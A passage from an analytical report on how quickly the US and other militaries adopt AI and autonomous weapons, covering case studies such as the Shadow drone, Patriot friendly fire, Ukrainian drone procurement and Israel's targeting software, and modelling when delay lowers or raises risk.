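The Army first paired Apache attack helicopters with drones on a 2006 deployment to Iraq. Task Force ODIN used both to look for roadside bombs and the people who planted them. Its soldiers modified the drones during the deployment, for example by adding equipment to relay radio messages where ground towers could not reach. A.T. Ball, who commanded the aviation brigade, told Steckler that pairing the aircraft raised the success rate of missions from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. Ball defined success as killing the enemy without American casualties. He was estimating his own unit's results, in a war where the enemy had little means of jamming or shooting down drones.

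The Army did not build on the experiment for almost a decade. It returned to the idea largely because it was about to lose its scout helicopter, the Kiowa Warrior, and had failed to buy a successor. According to War on the Rocks' *A Bleak Future for Army Aviation?*, the Comanche program cost nearly $7 billion. A second program stalled in 2008 after production costs nearly doubled, and budget cuts stopped a third five years later. The Army therefore reorganized some Apache squadrons to include Shadow drones, which would scout until a better option was available.

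*Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (Steckler, 2026) gives an insider's account of what followed. The Army picked the Shadow because it already owned the drone, which was cheaper than the armed Gray Eagle and could send live video to an Apache cockpit. But the Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely. It needed a runway, which limited squadrons that were training to operate from rough ground, and people compared its noise to that of a flying lawnmower. A badly placed antenna also interfered with the link to the helicopter, whose crew was already busy.

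The two groups of soldiers did not fit together well either. Apache crews were officers and warrant officers with long flight training. Drone operators were lower-paid enlisted soldiers who had trained on the other side of the country, and their superiors often gave them menial work. A former operator told Steckler that an infantry brigade had considered the Shadow a "valued asset", but aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

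Some squadrons deployed without their Shadows, but the Army continued the project until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Officers who questioned it were told that poor leadership or lack of effort explained the results. Steckler's own squadron became the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, largely for making the pairing work in gunnery exercises, but it had arranged the training conditions around the drone's weaknesses. The Army was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the project.

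Steckler spent years on the project and is not a neutral witness, but the operator, a company commander and an officer who later led another squadron give similar accounts. The Army could use the Shadow without waiting for a new purchase, so slow acquisition was not the immediate obstacle. It had mattered earlier, because three failed helicopter programs had left the Army looking for a stopgap.

Two kinds of caution worked badly here. Aviation leaders resisted anything that might displace helicopters, so they treated the Shadow drone as an accessory. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation center, warned that a larger drone fleet would take resources away from crewed aircraft. Units also investigated drone crashes almost as thoroughly as helicopter crashes, although nobody was on board. Crews became reluctant to push the Shadow to its limits, so the Army took longer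 to learn that it did not suit the job.

The same culture could make dangerous AI harder to remove. A squadron that reports success with a drone it leaves at home might also report success with targeting software that its officers privately distrust. With the Shadow, the main loss was time and money, but faulty targeting software could keep recommending the wrong buildings while headquarters received favorable reports about it.

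### Money and organizational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz offers a general explanation for why some military innovations spread faster than others. Under his adoption-capacity theory, the speed depends on an innovation's financial cost and on the organizational change needed to use it well. The financial cost depends on the price of the equipment and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organizational change can include new units, careers and ways of fighting.

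An innovation that needs a lot of money but little reorganization should spread among rich militaries. One that is cheap but disruptive favors young or flexible organizations, which may overtake richer rivals. Few navies mastered aircraft carriers, which required both heavy spending and major reorganization. Horowitz judges an organization's ability to change by how narrowly it defines its main task, how much it experiments and how old it is. An old service with a fixed idea of its purpose should therefore struggle with disruptive innovations even when it has plenty of money.

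Tanks between the world wars illustrate the second drawback. The Modern War Institute's *The Future of Drones in the US Army* recounts that France and Germany both had tanks, but Germany organized fast-moving formations around them. The US Army made two opposite mistakes, according to a 2026 essay in War Room, the Army War College's online journal. It let aviation become a separate arm with its own aims, and it treated tanks as support for older branches. The Shadow project repeated the mistake the Army had made with tanks.

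Parts of the table support the theory. Phalanx and Aegis both defended ships against missiles, and the Navy developed them at about the same time. NavWeaps describes Phalanx as a self-contained mounting that needs little deck space or wiring, so a ship could add one without changing much else. The first prototype went to sea in 1973, and the Navy ran operational tests in 1977 and installed the gun on a carrier in 1980. Aegis required more reorganization. Although the Navy reused an existing destroyer design, engineers had to link the system's computers to sensors and weapons across the whole ship. In 1976 the Navy created an office under Rear Admiral Wayne Meyer with authority over both the combat system and the ships, the first time it had given an equipment office control of shipbuilding. But Aegis was also far more expensive and technically harder than Phalanx, so organization cannot explain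 all of the difference in how long they took.

The Mk 24 also fits the theory, since it hung from an existing bomb rack and let patrol crews keep doing their existing job. The Mk 32 used the same body and would have required little more of its users, yet it took eight years. Explaining the difference in timing requires either adding urgency to the theory or counting it as part of a government's willingness to pay.

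Ground-collision avoidance fits Horowitz's theory worst. The system was cheap by the standards of fighter aircraft and required no new units or tactics. Horowitz could count the pilots' reluctance as an organizational obstacle, but the theory loses much of its predictive power if any resistance can be counted after it appears. The Apache–Shadow case raises a similar difficulty. The Army reorganized its squadrons, which looks like the change the theory requires, but it left the status, training and purpose of drone crews much as they were.

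A list like this cannot fully test Horowitz's theory, which is mainly meant to explain how innovations spread after someone has shown that they work. Most of the years in the table were spent making something work for the first time. The theory is more useful after fielding, when a service already has a drone or a program and must decide how much to change for it.

### Beliefs behind the American drone arsenal

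In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that technology, budgets and threats left room for several different arsenals of unmanned weapons, and that beliefs did much to determine which one the United States built. After Vietnam, many officials believed that the public would not tolerate heavy American casualties. Many also came to believe that computers and precise weapons were transforming war. People who held these views promoted drones and guided missiles when a crisis or a new administration gave them the chance.

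Each service then judged the proposals by how well they fit its identity. A service led by pilots would more readily accept a drone that helped pilots than one that replaced them. On this account, the choice of weapons depended at least as much on what influential people wanted from technology as on what the technology could do.

The Predator supports the argument. It began as an unarmed surveillance aircraft. General John Jumper, a fighter pilot, pushed to arm it, and government lawyers spent months deciding whether doing so would break a treaty on ground-launched missiles. The Air Force first fired a missile from a Predator in February 2001, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan by October, after the attacks of September 11. The war mainly removed the remaining hesitation, because the aircraft, the missile and a senior sponsor were already in place.

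The X-47B landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refueled in the air in 2015, showing that a drone could do two of the hardest things naval aviators do. The Navy then gave up its plan for a follow-on drone that could scout and strike, and asked for an unmanned tanker to refuel its crewed fighters. One would expect this from a service that values its pilots if Schneider and Macdonald are right. But the Navy was also short of tanking capacity, and a tanker was cheaper and easier to build than a stealthy bomber.

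Distrust in the lower ranks can slow adoption even after senior leaders have agreed to it. Macdonald and Schneider earlier surveyed American troops who direct air strikes and found that these troops preferred crewed aircraft when friendly soldiers were close to the enemy. Many wanted a pilot who shared some of the danger and could see the situation from above. Like the warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis, the troops were responsible for people a mistake could kill.

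This kind of resistance is a better safeguard than a late budget because it comes from people thinking about what might go wrong. But it is unreliable, since troops may distrust a good system because it is unfamiliar or trust a bad one because it has worked so far. They also have more reason to worry about mistakes that harm their own side than about those that harm strangers.

### Patriot's friendly fire

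The Patriot missile system took 17 years to reach service and had been in service for 21 years by the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If long development reliably made autonomous weapons safe, Patriot should have been among the Army's safest weapons.

Crews could run the Patriot missile system in a semi-automatic or an automatic mode. In a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank, the psychologist John Hawley describes Patriot as one of the first American weapons with "lethal autonomy", meaning that it could use lethal force with little or no direct human oversight. Hawley first worked on the system in the late 1970s and found that the human side of automation was often the hardest to get right.

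During the invasion, Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American fighter, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a battery south of Najaf locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot fired first and disabled it with a radar-seeking missile, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported at the time. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called Patriot's friendly-fire rate unacceptable and put it at 18 percent of engagements. That matches two friendly-fire engagements out of 11, since Patriot also appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. Even the low end would be alarming in a war with many friendly aircraft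 in the air and very few enemy ones.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, set up a task force to investigate. According to SpaceNews, the task force concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed poorly, and crews could not combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors. The task force still judged the system a "substantial success" overall.

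The Army knew about the identification problem before the war. Too few aircraft had been positively identified during earlier exercises and tests in the region, according to a July 2003 briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The task force wrote that the fault was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

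Testing had therefore given warning of the problem, but the warning did not lead to an adequate repair or strict enough limits on how crews used the weapon. A longer development period would have helped only if somebody had used it to work on identification. Even a long program can rush its testing, and this one did so to meet its schedule. In 1977 the Army moved the planned start of production forward by almost three years, from 1983 to 1980, and replaced the third phase of development and operational tests with a smaller check and a later evaluation. There is no evidence that the missing tests would have prevented the shootdowns a quarter of a century later.

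A present-day Patriot defending a base under a crew's supervision would probably be exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09. The directive's testing rules would still apply, and the tests might reveal the same identification problem that the Army's exercises did.

After the deaths, the Army briefing advised crews to operate Patriot manually instead of automatically. Manual operation limits the danger to friendly aircraft, but a crew facing a ballistic missile may have only seconds to respond. Better identification would have made the weapon safer in either mode.

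## How fast other militaries adopt AI

The American record cannot show whether slow adoption is typical of armed forces or specific to a rich country that has not had to fight for its survival. Ukraine, Israel, China and Britain offer a rough test because they face different dangers and check their weapons in different ways. The evidence is best for Ukraine, whose officials describe their procedures openly and want foreign companies to use them.

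### Ukraine before and after the invasion

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took about 11 years on average to acquire a new weapon, according to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. GAO's average for the Pentagon's largest programs is about the same, though it covers different equipment. Ukraine's average has since fallen to 18 months, and to as little as six months for small expendable systems. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, by the former Ukrainian government adviser Kateryna Bondar, gives typical times for each stage of acquisition.

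| Stage | Before 2022 | Since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | 3 to 6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3 to 20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Approval for use | 1 to 2 years | Often 2 weeks for drones and electronic warfare; up to 3 months for other equipment |
| Contracting | 6 months to a year | 1 to 6 months |
| Manufacture and delivery | 2 to 5 years | 3 months to a year |

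Faster prototyping saved more time than faster approval. Companies now adapt commercial technology at their own expense, so the military starts with a working drone instead of a proposal from a state design bureau.

The old delays did little to improve weapons. Ukraine met only 13 percent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment between 2014 and 2020, according to former defense minister Oleksii Reznikov. About a fifth of the research projects under way in 2020 had lasted 20 years or more and produced little, and officials told CSIS that many were used for corruption. Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces in Donbas in those years, so a limited war had not been enough to speed up procurement.

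In Ukraine, a new weapon used to go through factory tests, state trials before a military commission, codification (which gives it a NATO stock number) and approval for operation. Approving one or two drones could take up to two years, Reznikov said in Egypt Independent's *Ukraine’s army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*. New systems now need only the approval for operation. The manufacturer submits five documents, including information on the weapon's purpose, design and test results, and a ministry commission reviews them. In 2024 the government cut the official time limit from 20 days to 10. For drones and electronic warfare, a directorate of the General Staff runs the tests and issues the approval. These approvals are valid only in wartime, and officials expect every system to go through the full process after the war.

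Ukraine's government removed more checks in 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. The state no longer has to confirm that it needs a product before evaluating it. Manufacturers approve their own technical specifications. For drones and tactical electronic warfare, the manufacturer's own quality certificate, stating that the product meets those specifications, is enough for a purchase without additional state oversight.

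Ukraine has kept some screening. Soldiers with combat experience sit on the commissions that evaluate drones and have the decisive say, and trials include real jamming. Since March 2026, the General Staff has also used software that ranks drones by their results at the front to help decide which ones to order again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). Drones already in stock reach units in nine days. The ranking can weed out drones that miss, but only after soldiers have relied on them. A record of hits also would not show whether a drone had hit the wrong people.

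Ukrainian unit commanders can buy drones without the General Staff's approval, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement*. This protects units when headquarters misjudges what they need. Senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by video, and later resisted drones controlled through fiber-optic cable, because both seemed low-tech. Steckler reports that Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overrode these doubts.

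### Testing foreign weapons at the front

In July 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed technology incubator, invited foreign companies to test their weapons in the war in Ukraine (Desmarais, *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*, 2025). Companies in the "Test in Ukraine" program can run their own trials with front-line users or have Brave1 coordinate the trials and send them a report, according to Digital State, a Ukrainian government site. The German manufacturer Diehl was the first foreign company to take part. By May 2026 hundreds of companies had applied and dozens of systems were in testing, some of them at the front (UNN, *Western arms manufacturers are lining up to test their technologies*).

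The program does reveal faults. The British startup Occam Industries brought an AI system for controlling drones to the program and learned that its European hardware could not withstand front-line conditions, which testing on a peacetime range might not have shown.

Sullivan objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians are harmed when a weapon fails, while foreign companies get the data. The head of Brave1 promotes the program partly by saying that nobody has to wait months for a testing permit. Ukraine's soldiers may still prefer an unproven weapon to none, but some units also have a financial reason to accept a trial. They charge Western companies a fee to fly the companies' drones in battle, according to The Reset's *Drone Wars*, a newsletter by the British politician Tom Tugendhat.

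### Why most Ukrainian drones still have pilots

Mykhailo Fedorov, another former defense minister, said drones account for about 95 percent of battlefield strikes (quoted in Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). In most of them, AI helps a pilot instead of replacing one. The most common form of help is terminal guidance, in which the pilot selects an object on the screen and the drone keeps flying toward it even if jamming cuts the link. The Pentagon would class such a drone as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target.

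The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* explains the technical limits on drone autonomy. A drone most needs autonomy when it has lost its connection, so its software has to run on a small onboard computer instead of in a distant data center. Much of the video available for training comes from cheap analog cameras. Bondar told the newspaper that the software could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a soldier from a civilian or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one.

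AI targeting also has trouble with moving targets. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tried it, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled vehicles on uneven ground poorly. The pilot expected more use of fiber-optic drones, which jammers cannot block and which leave a human pilot in control.

Some of the caution is deliberate. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine is unlikely to let its long-range drones choose their own targets soon, because they spend so much time flying over Russian cities. UNITED24 Media, a state-backed outlet, reports in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that the defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy framework for autonomous weapons.

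It also repeats the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's claim that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to an operator. By his account, drones sent afterward showed that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. His account is the only public evidence for the attack. If it is right, Ukrainian forces have used such a weapon at least once, either before the present rule or despite it.

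### What autonomous guidance adds

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military's goal was to have AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. Later reports describe rapid growth but don't give the share Ukraine reached. Terminal guidance spread widely among short-range FPV drones in 2025 and among longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

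According to a defense source in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet attack drones in the three months before September 2026, or about 110 a day, and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The American-made Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometers and can detect, track and attack targets by itself. The source did not say how often a person chose the target first.

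AI navigation raised the share of drones that reached their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to CSIS. CSIS estimates that this cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. Training on the autonomous functions can take as little as 30 minutes.

These numbers come from interviews, not from a trial that held the pilots, targets and jamming constant. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules, claims a similar rise from 20 to 80 percent, based on preliminary results from one brigade. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI drones. The military also counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success. The improvement is large enough that it is probably real, but it shows only that more drones reach the target a pilot chose, not that software can choose targets well.

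Ukraine and Russia are both moving toward more autonomous drones. In June 2026 Ukraine reported that an interceptor had automated 95 percent of the work of destroying a Russian Shahed attack drone, leaving the operator one click. The manufacturer went from prototype to combat in less than a year, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). Shaheds are a fairly safe first target for automation because they carry no crew. On December 2, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, and some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis' *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

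### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's best-known military AI is targeting software. The Gospel mainly recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

Sullivan's comparison of 50 targets a year with 100 a day comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military. Kochavi gave the figures in a 2023 newspaper interview, before Hamas's attack that October, and was describing an 11-day war in May 2021. At 100 a day, 11 days would be 1,100 targets, which is 22 times the old annual total, even though the daily rate is 730 times the old one. Kochavi also said that the military attacked only about half of the targets.

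The most detailed account of how Lavender was reviewed before use is an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and found about 90 percent correct. About two weeks into the war, the army authorized officers to rely on Lavender's lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

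The army disputes this, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the army has not published an error rate or records of individual decisions. Kreps notes in *AI on the Frontline* (2025) that public reporting does not make clear what data the Gospel uses. Commanders who cannot trace the data behind a recommendation will struggle to explain a strike or learn from a mistake.

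If the officers' account is right, the army measured the software's error rate and used the software anyway, so a lack of testing was not the main problem. A sample of several hundred is large enough to reveal a 10 percent error rate. On a list of 37,000 people, that rate would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked.

### China's contracts and its doubts

The Central Military Commission, the Chinese Communist Party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), oversees weapons purchases through its Equipment Development Department. A major weapon normally goes through a feasibility study, design, engineering development, and formal approval, first of the design and then of production. Private companies need security and quality credentials for much of this work, which favors state-owned arms manufacturers.

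Corruption is another obstacle for China's military. In July 2023 its Equipment Development Department asked the public to report wrongdoing in procurement as far back as October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that period, lost his post as defense minister three months later, and the party expelled him for bribery in 2024. Such purges could make procurement more honest, but they also give officials a reason to avoid approving unusual purchases.

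Contract records show that the PLA nevertheless buys a lot of AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 purchasing records from April to November 2020, and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later CSET study found 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were young private companies, so the credential requirements had not kept newcomers out. The records omit the most secret purchases, and a contract does not show that a unit received a working system or uses it.

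China's 2019 defense white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In September 2025 the PLA paraded unmanned aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles through Beijing, which showed that the machines existed but not how many units could operate them. According to Steckler, the PLA is also reportedly training soldiers to deceive enemy AI by corrupting its data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms.

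Chinese specialists are less confident in military AI than the country's parades suggest. A 2024 CSET study of Chinese journal articles found that officers and engineers worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. American testers have similar worries. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data and few chances to discover these faults in use. China appears to buy AI quickly, but there is not enough public evidence to show that it also puts it into use quickly.

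### Britain and NATO

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review reserved 10 percent of equipment spending for new technology and called for a "digital targeting web" to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons, as The Reset recounts. The review also aimed to have contracts signed within two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial products. Earlier, in January 2025, a parliamentary committee found a gap between the defense ministry's rhetoric about AI and what it was doing.

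Militaries outside the United States have also adopted targeting software faster than other equipment. Britain and NATO did so without being at war. The British Army signed contracts for Asgard, a network of sensors, targeting software and attack drones, in early 2025 and tried it in Estonia that May. NATO's military headquarters bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed.

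Quick purchases have not produced common rules for using the software. NATO officials told Kreps that member states require different levels of confidence before acting on an AI system's output. Given the same recommendation, one ally might fire while another waits for a person to check it.

### Three explanations compared

Three factors could each explain why some militaries adopt AI faster than others: how much danger the country faces, how much the military itself loses when one drone or recommendation turns out to be bad, and how independent the reviewers are.

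| Case | Threat to national survival | Cost of a failed unit to the military | Independence of reviewers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Extreme since 2022 | Often under $1,000 for a small drone | Low; manufacturers certify quality, though soldiers help evaluate | Drone approval often takes two weeks |
| Israel | Serious, but lower in 2021 than after October 2023 | Low for a wrong recommendation | Low; the army checks itself in secret | Targeting software in wartime use by 2021 |
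| China | No current war | Low for software, high for ships and aircraft | Low; the party controls the military | Many contracts, unknown use |
| Britain | No current war | Low for software, high for ships and aircraft | Moderate; Parliament publishes criticism | Months for targeting software; a two-year goal just to contract for platforms |
| United States | No current threat to survival | Low for software, high for ships and aircraft | Higher for large programs, but weaker since 2025 | Months for software, about 11 years for large programs |

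Reviewer independence explains the least about how fast militaries adopt AI. Ukraine had no strong independent reviewers before 2022 and still adopted AI very slowly, so weak outside review may allow fast adoption but isn't enough to cause it.

The threat to its survival best explains Ukraine's sudden change. Ukraine cut its approval time from years to weeks after the invasion, with many of the same officials in place, but had not done so during eight years of smaller-scale fighting. Such a threat does not explain why Israel used the Gospel in 2021 or why NATO bought Maven in peacetime. India also deployed Akashteer, an AI air-defense network, in 2024 before it had fully codified the procedures for using it, according to Kreps.

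More of the comparisons fit the explanation that militaries adopt technology faster when a failure would be less serious. Software and cheap drones moved faster than ships and aircraft in nearly every country with available evidence. Even Ukraine kept a separate, more traditional system for buying tanks, missiles and artillery, though it faced the same threat. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory also implies that cheap technology requiring little reorganization would spread first. The main exception is Ukraine before 2022, when approval for even a small drone could take two years. Fast adoption seems to be possible when failure is less serious, and a grave threat can then push a slow government to adopt faster.

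An army's own losses from a mistake do not include the harm to civilians that Sullivan emphasizes. If armies adopt AI fastest where those losses are small, they may not be cautious where the danger to civilians is large.

Five countries are too few to establish any of the three explanations firmly. The explanations also overlap, since a government fighting for survival will accept more failed drones and listen less to reviewers. The measures of speed differ too, with approval times for Ukraine, target counts for Israel and contracts for China. Comparisons within one country are more reliable, although cheap commercial drones also improved greatly during the years when Ukraine changed its rules. A better test may come when the war ends and Ukraine's wartime approvals expire. If Ukraine sped up approvals because its survival was at stake, the state trials should return, even for drones that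 still cost a few hundred dollars.

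## When delay lowers risk and when it raises it

If Ukraine brings back state trials for drones after the war, new models will reach soldiers later. They will also fail less often if the trials find faults and manufacturers fix them. If the trials are a formality, soldiers will keep their old drones for longer and then receive new ones with unfixed faults. People who claim that slow procedures keep military AI safe usually don't explain how the delay makes it safer.

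### Counting failures

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. In an example with invented numbers, a command would use targeting software 1,000 times a year for five years, and the software would fail in 2 percent of uses.

| What the command does | Uses | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields the software at once and never fixes it | 5,000 | 2 percent | 100 |
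| Waits two years and fixes nothing | 3,000 | 2 percent | 60 |
| Waits two years while engineers fix faults | 3,000 | 0.5 percent | 15 |
| Fields it at once and installs the same fixes after two years | 2,000, then 3,000 | 2 percent, then 0.5 percent | 55 |

Delaying the software for two years without fixing it prevents 40 failures, because nobody uses it during that time. Fielding it immediately and fixing it later prevents slightly more.

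The table leaves out what the command does while it waits. The command still has to find targets, and people working by hand also make mistakes. If they are wrong 3 percent of the time, two years of their work adds 60 failures. Waiting without fixes then leads to 120 failures and waiting with fixes leads to 75, compared with 100 from immediate fielding. Delay without fixes helps only if the old method is safer than the new one. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for Maven because it has no published error rate.

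Software can also change how many decisions a command makes. A staff that makes 1,000 decisions a year with a 3 percent error rate makes 30 mistakes. If software let it make 10,000 decisions a year with a 2 percent error rate, it would make 200.

Suppose war breaks out in the sixth year and the command needs the software 10,000 times. If the software is already in service and still fails 2 percent of the time, it will fail 200 times. If procedures kept it out of service until the war and commanders then rush it to untrained users, the failure rate might be 4 percent, or 400 failures. Early fielding would then lead to 300 failures in total, including 100 in peacetime, compared with 400 from the wartime rush.

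War is not certain, and if its probability is *p*, early fielding leads to 100 + 200*p* expected failures and a wartime rush leads to 400*p*. The rush is worse only if *p* is above one half. Fear of such a rush is therefore a weak reason to field faulty software early, unless war is likely or would involve far more than 10,000 uses. Fixing the software for two years and then using it for three gives the best result, with 15 failures in peacetime and 50 in the war.

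### How waiting can make a system safer

Extra time helps most when testers spend it looking for faults. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, recounts that developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state but ran only 33. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. Although the budget process can delay a new program for years, in this case it rushed testing, where more time could have saved lives.

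The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, yet production began before its first test flight. Scharre concludes that a slow bureaucracy is "no defense against shoddy testing and premature fielding."

A military that waits may learn from other people's accidents. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on technological competition, quotes the researchers Geist and Lohn, who expect errors to be most likely in a "break-in period" just after AI makes something new possible. But that period won't end unless someone uses the technology, and militaries that wait can learn from early users only if they hear what went wrong.

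A military may learn little even from its own accidents. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a warship with the Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending toward them, although Aegis had correctly recorded it as climbing. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) traces part of the error to the display. In the 1970s an engineer at RCA, the main contractor, had argued that it should show how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing altitude. Without that feature, operators had to work out the rate by comparing readings during combat. The 153-page official investigation report referred to the captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA.

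Waiting can also keep a military from becoming dependent on an immature product. CSET's *AI Accidents* warns that models from 2020 could remain in use for decades, as COBOL, a programming language from 1960, has. A command that builds its procedures around a weak early model may find it expensive to switch to a better one.

Governments can use a delay to agree on rules. In Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), former Navy secretary Richard Danzig cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. Many experts in the 1960s expected dozens of nuclear powers, but there are nine, and Danzig thinks arms control, though imperfect, made the world safer. But time alone does not produce such agreements. Sullivan thinks even modest international efforts to put legal limits on military AI "appear dead on arrival." If so, a two-year delay would end with much the same rules.

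### How waiting can make a system more dangerous

Delay can raise risk by holding up a repair. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. As Ding recounts, specialists knew about the error and had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. More testing would not have saved the soldiers, who needed the patch sooner. A new AI model may likewise fix old faults while introducing new ones, so a review that blocks the model also blocks the fixes.

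Ding argues more generally that the military's usual way of buying software makes accidents more likely. Operators usually try a system late in development, when changing the basic design costs too much. One study of military aviation accidents found that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affected safety came at the concept stage. Hawley, the psychologist who worked on Patriot, recalled that an early interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

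Ding contrasts this with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, whose engineers worked in short cycles with the people using it. When demand overloaded the program, the engineers fixed it within 12 hours. This evidence is limited because the evacuation lasted only 17 days and Ding compares one success with three accidents, not with accident rates across many programs. The cases still show that a long process can postpone the discovery of faults until it is too late to fix them.

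People may also use unapproved tools while they wait. An officer without an approved chatbot might paste a sensitive document into a commercial one on a personal phone. How often this happens in the military is unclear, so the argument rests mostly on common sense. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, orders agencies to close the gap between commercially available models and those that national security staff can use. A wider gap makes unapproved tools more tempting. In the invented example, if staff made a fifth of the planned uses unofficially during the two-year wait, they would cause about eight failures, and testers would probably never hear of them. The chatbots that the Pentagon approved in December 2025 should have reduced the temptation for ordinary office work.

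When war comes suddenly, troops may not be trained to use even a mature weapon. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and experienced Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterward. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but according to Steckler, several more months passed, with crashes linked to pilot error, before Ukraine could fly them consistently. If the weapon is immature, it can also fail in use. The United States rushed the B-29 into production during the Second World War before testing was complete, and lost more of the bombers to engine problems than to enemy fire.

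Targeting software is easier to distribute than F-16s, but its users also need preparation. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that relying too heavily on automated advice can cause knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. They recommend better training, design and working procedures, which are hard to provide in the first week of a war.

Long delays also give officials a reason to attack every check at once. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the Pentagon would treat barriers in testing, contracting, data sharing and network approval as operational risks, and added, "we are blowing up these barriers." He had already cut most of the civilian staff at DOT&E, the testing office. People angry about years of waiting may not distinguish delays caused by a late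 budget from delays caused by a failed test, even though only the failed test is evidence that the weapon does not work.

### The M-16 rifle and untested body armor

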